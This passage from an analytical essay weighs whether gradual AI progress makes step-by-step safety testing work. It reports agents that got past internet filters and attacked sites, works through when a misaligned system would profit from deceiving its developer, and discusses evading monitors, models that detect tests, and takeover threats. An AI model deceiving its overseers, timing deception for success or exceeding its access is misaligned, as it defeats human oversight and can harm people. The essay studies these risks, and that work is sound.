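The last resort in Albanie's answer is to stop, but continuity has no bearing on whether a company will. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures, and said it would arrange its finances so that it could afford to. By 2026, it could still choose to pause, but no longer promised to do so even if other developers did not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

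This is a reasonable description of the incentives, but it considerably weakens the argument for step-by-step testing. A test that shows a model to be too dangerous is useful only if somebody acts on the result. If every developer thinks its own pause would only hand the lead to a rival, none of them would stop, even with accurate forecasts and working tests.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in August and September 2026. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. This is roughly how a capability framework should operate, since a judgement about capability led to a pause.

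OpenAI's training pauses had different triggers. In July, the company found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it halted other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed this halt to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got past an internet filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents over the summer instead.

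These events show that a leading company can stop for a while during a race. They also show that the warning may come from an incident rather than a test. By the time OpenAI paused its training, agents had already acted outside the limits the company had set.

### Tests that give no clear answer

Step-by-step testing depends on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic found telling them apart harder than it had expected. Its models began to pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can know biology without being able to help someone build a weapon. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

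In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that ability with confidence. The judgement also relied more on subjective opinion than the company wanted.

In both cases, the models improved more or less as expected, without a jump in capability, but they reached the ceiling of the available tests. Treating an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic did, keeps a developer safe for one threshold, provided the stronger safeguards exist. This is harder to sustain at higher thresholds, because a developer whose tests are all at their ceiling can't tell whether its models are just past the last threshold or close to the next. Unclear results also do little to persuade governments or rivals to act, as Anthropic learned when it tried to use its thresholds to build agreement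 about the risks.

Under-elicitation causes the opposite error by making a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer's tests elicit only the capabilities that a model with a third of the effective compute would show under ideal prompting. A sixfold buffer then shrinks to a factor of two. If the error is constant, the test results still lie on a smooth curve, so the developer won't notice the problem until someone else finds a better way to use the model.

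In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to allow for later improvements to a model by counting it as dangerous if further training costing less than 1% of the original run could make it so. But a developer can check for this only with the methods it knows about.

### When behaviour changes abruptly

Approximate continuity is an assumption about what AI systems can do, not about what they will choose to do. Choices can flip suddenly even when abilities grow smoothly. Suppose that a misaligned system would gain $G$ by successfully deceiving its developer and lose $L$ if it were caught. If its chance of success is $p$, deception pays when

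$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If $p$ rises by a few percentage points with each generation and the possible gain is four times the possible loss, the system behaves perfectly until $p$ reaches 20% and then starts to deceive. A developer that extrapolated from the earlier models' behaviour would have predicted no deception.

The developer would probably still get a warning in this case, because the first attempts would fail about four times in five. But if the system would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it would wait until $p$ reached 90%, and about nine in ten of its first attempts would succeed. Heavy penalties for deception might therefore lead to fewer attempts but also less warning. The example assumes that the system calculates its interests consistently. A less consistent system might try too early or at random, which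 would make it easier to catch.

Kulveit relies on something like this in *Continuity Assumptions*. He expects "proto-deceptive" systems that have some tendency to deceive but are bad at it. A developer could watch for them by running tripwires, which are tests that tempt a model to deceive, throughout training. Because a model can't go from hopeless at deception to unstoppable in a single training step, the developer would have time to see the danger growing and slow down. It would also learn which alignment methods work, and its evidence might convince people who doubted the risk.

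That argument is good where ability is concerned, but a tripwire records only the deception that a model attempts, so it works best on systems that overestimate themselves. A reader of the essay raised a more general doubt: tiny changes in the settings of a completely continuous system can lead to very different final states. For example, a slight push decides which valley a ball on a ridge rolls into. The reader thought this almost certainly applied to the results of training. If so, two models with nearly the same inputs and abilities could have quite different goals.

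Smooth benchmark scores don't show how often this happens, so it has to be studied empirically. Shah and colleagues don't rely entirely on alignment staying stable. They would try to train an aligned model, but they would also use monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm if it turned out to be misaligned, much as a security team guards against an employee who might be a spy. Whether these controls work depends mainly on what the model can do, so approximate continuity supports them more directly than it supports alignment. A developer could forecast how good its next model will be at evading a monitor and improve the monitor in time.

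### The first dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system capable of killing everyone, and that nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Their position allows some measures of progress to change smoothly. According to a reader's comment under *Continuity Assumptions*, they expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves afterwards, but doubt that these will be the curves with the most practical impact or that anyone can identify the useful ones in advance.

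Another reader restated the argument to fit a world where capability grows gradually. At some point, an AI system becomes able to kill everyone. Its developer must have trained and tested it without giving it the opportunity to do so, since otherwise it could have killed everyone during the test. After release, the system has that opportunity. This difference between testing and use matters enormously, even if the system is only slightly more capable than the one released the day before.

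This objection is serious because smaller steps don't remove it. They make each model closer in ability to its predecessor, which helps with failures that grow with ability, but the old model's good behaviour still isn't evidence about a choice it never had. The developer could try to simulate that choice in a sandbox, but the simulation would have to offer the same options as the real world and also convince the system that it was real. Anthropic expects that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

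Kulveit replies that if systems exist "somewhere in between" harmless and overwhelming, people will probably have more than one try. A system might be able to do considerable damage without being able to kill everyone, so people would survive its failures. They could also use such systems to help align stronger ones. Under a true discontinuity, people would have no such systems to learn from before the decisive attempt.

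His reply is convincing if dangerous opportunities also arrive gradually. Whether a model steals a small amount of money today is then evidence about whether a later model that could steal a fortune would do so. The reply is less convincing if a sufficiently patient system passes up small opportunities because it expects larger ones. Such patience also made deception hard to detect in the earlier calculation, so the two objections partly depend on the same assumption.

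Kulveit also questions whether there has to be a first system that can kill everyone. No single AI can do that now, and he wants to keep it that way by strengthening the rest of the world as AI improves. The second reader doubted this was realistic. It would require defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, tricks that lead to nuclear war and many other threats, all ready before an uncontrolled AI could exploit the gaps. Some defences may be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. People would also have to obey laws, coordinate with other countries and decide how far to trust their own AI, none of which would slow down a hostile system.

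If ten such defences each had an independent 90% chance of being ready in time, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten were ready. The true odds may be better, because one missing defence needn't be fatal and the same preparations can help against several threats. Approximate continuity gives the defenders a better idea of what is coming, but it doesn't give them an advantage over the attackers.

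Kulveit himself warns that "continuity does not imply safety". He can imagine developers aligning each human-level system almost perfectly, yet people still ending up powerless and with no idea of what is going on. Each system would do what its user asked, but together they could still produce a result nobody wanted. No test of a single model would detect this, however small the steps between models. Shah and colleagues call such dangers structural risks and exclude them from their plan because a developer acting alone can do little about them.
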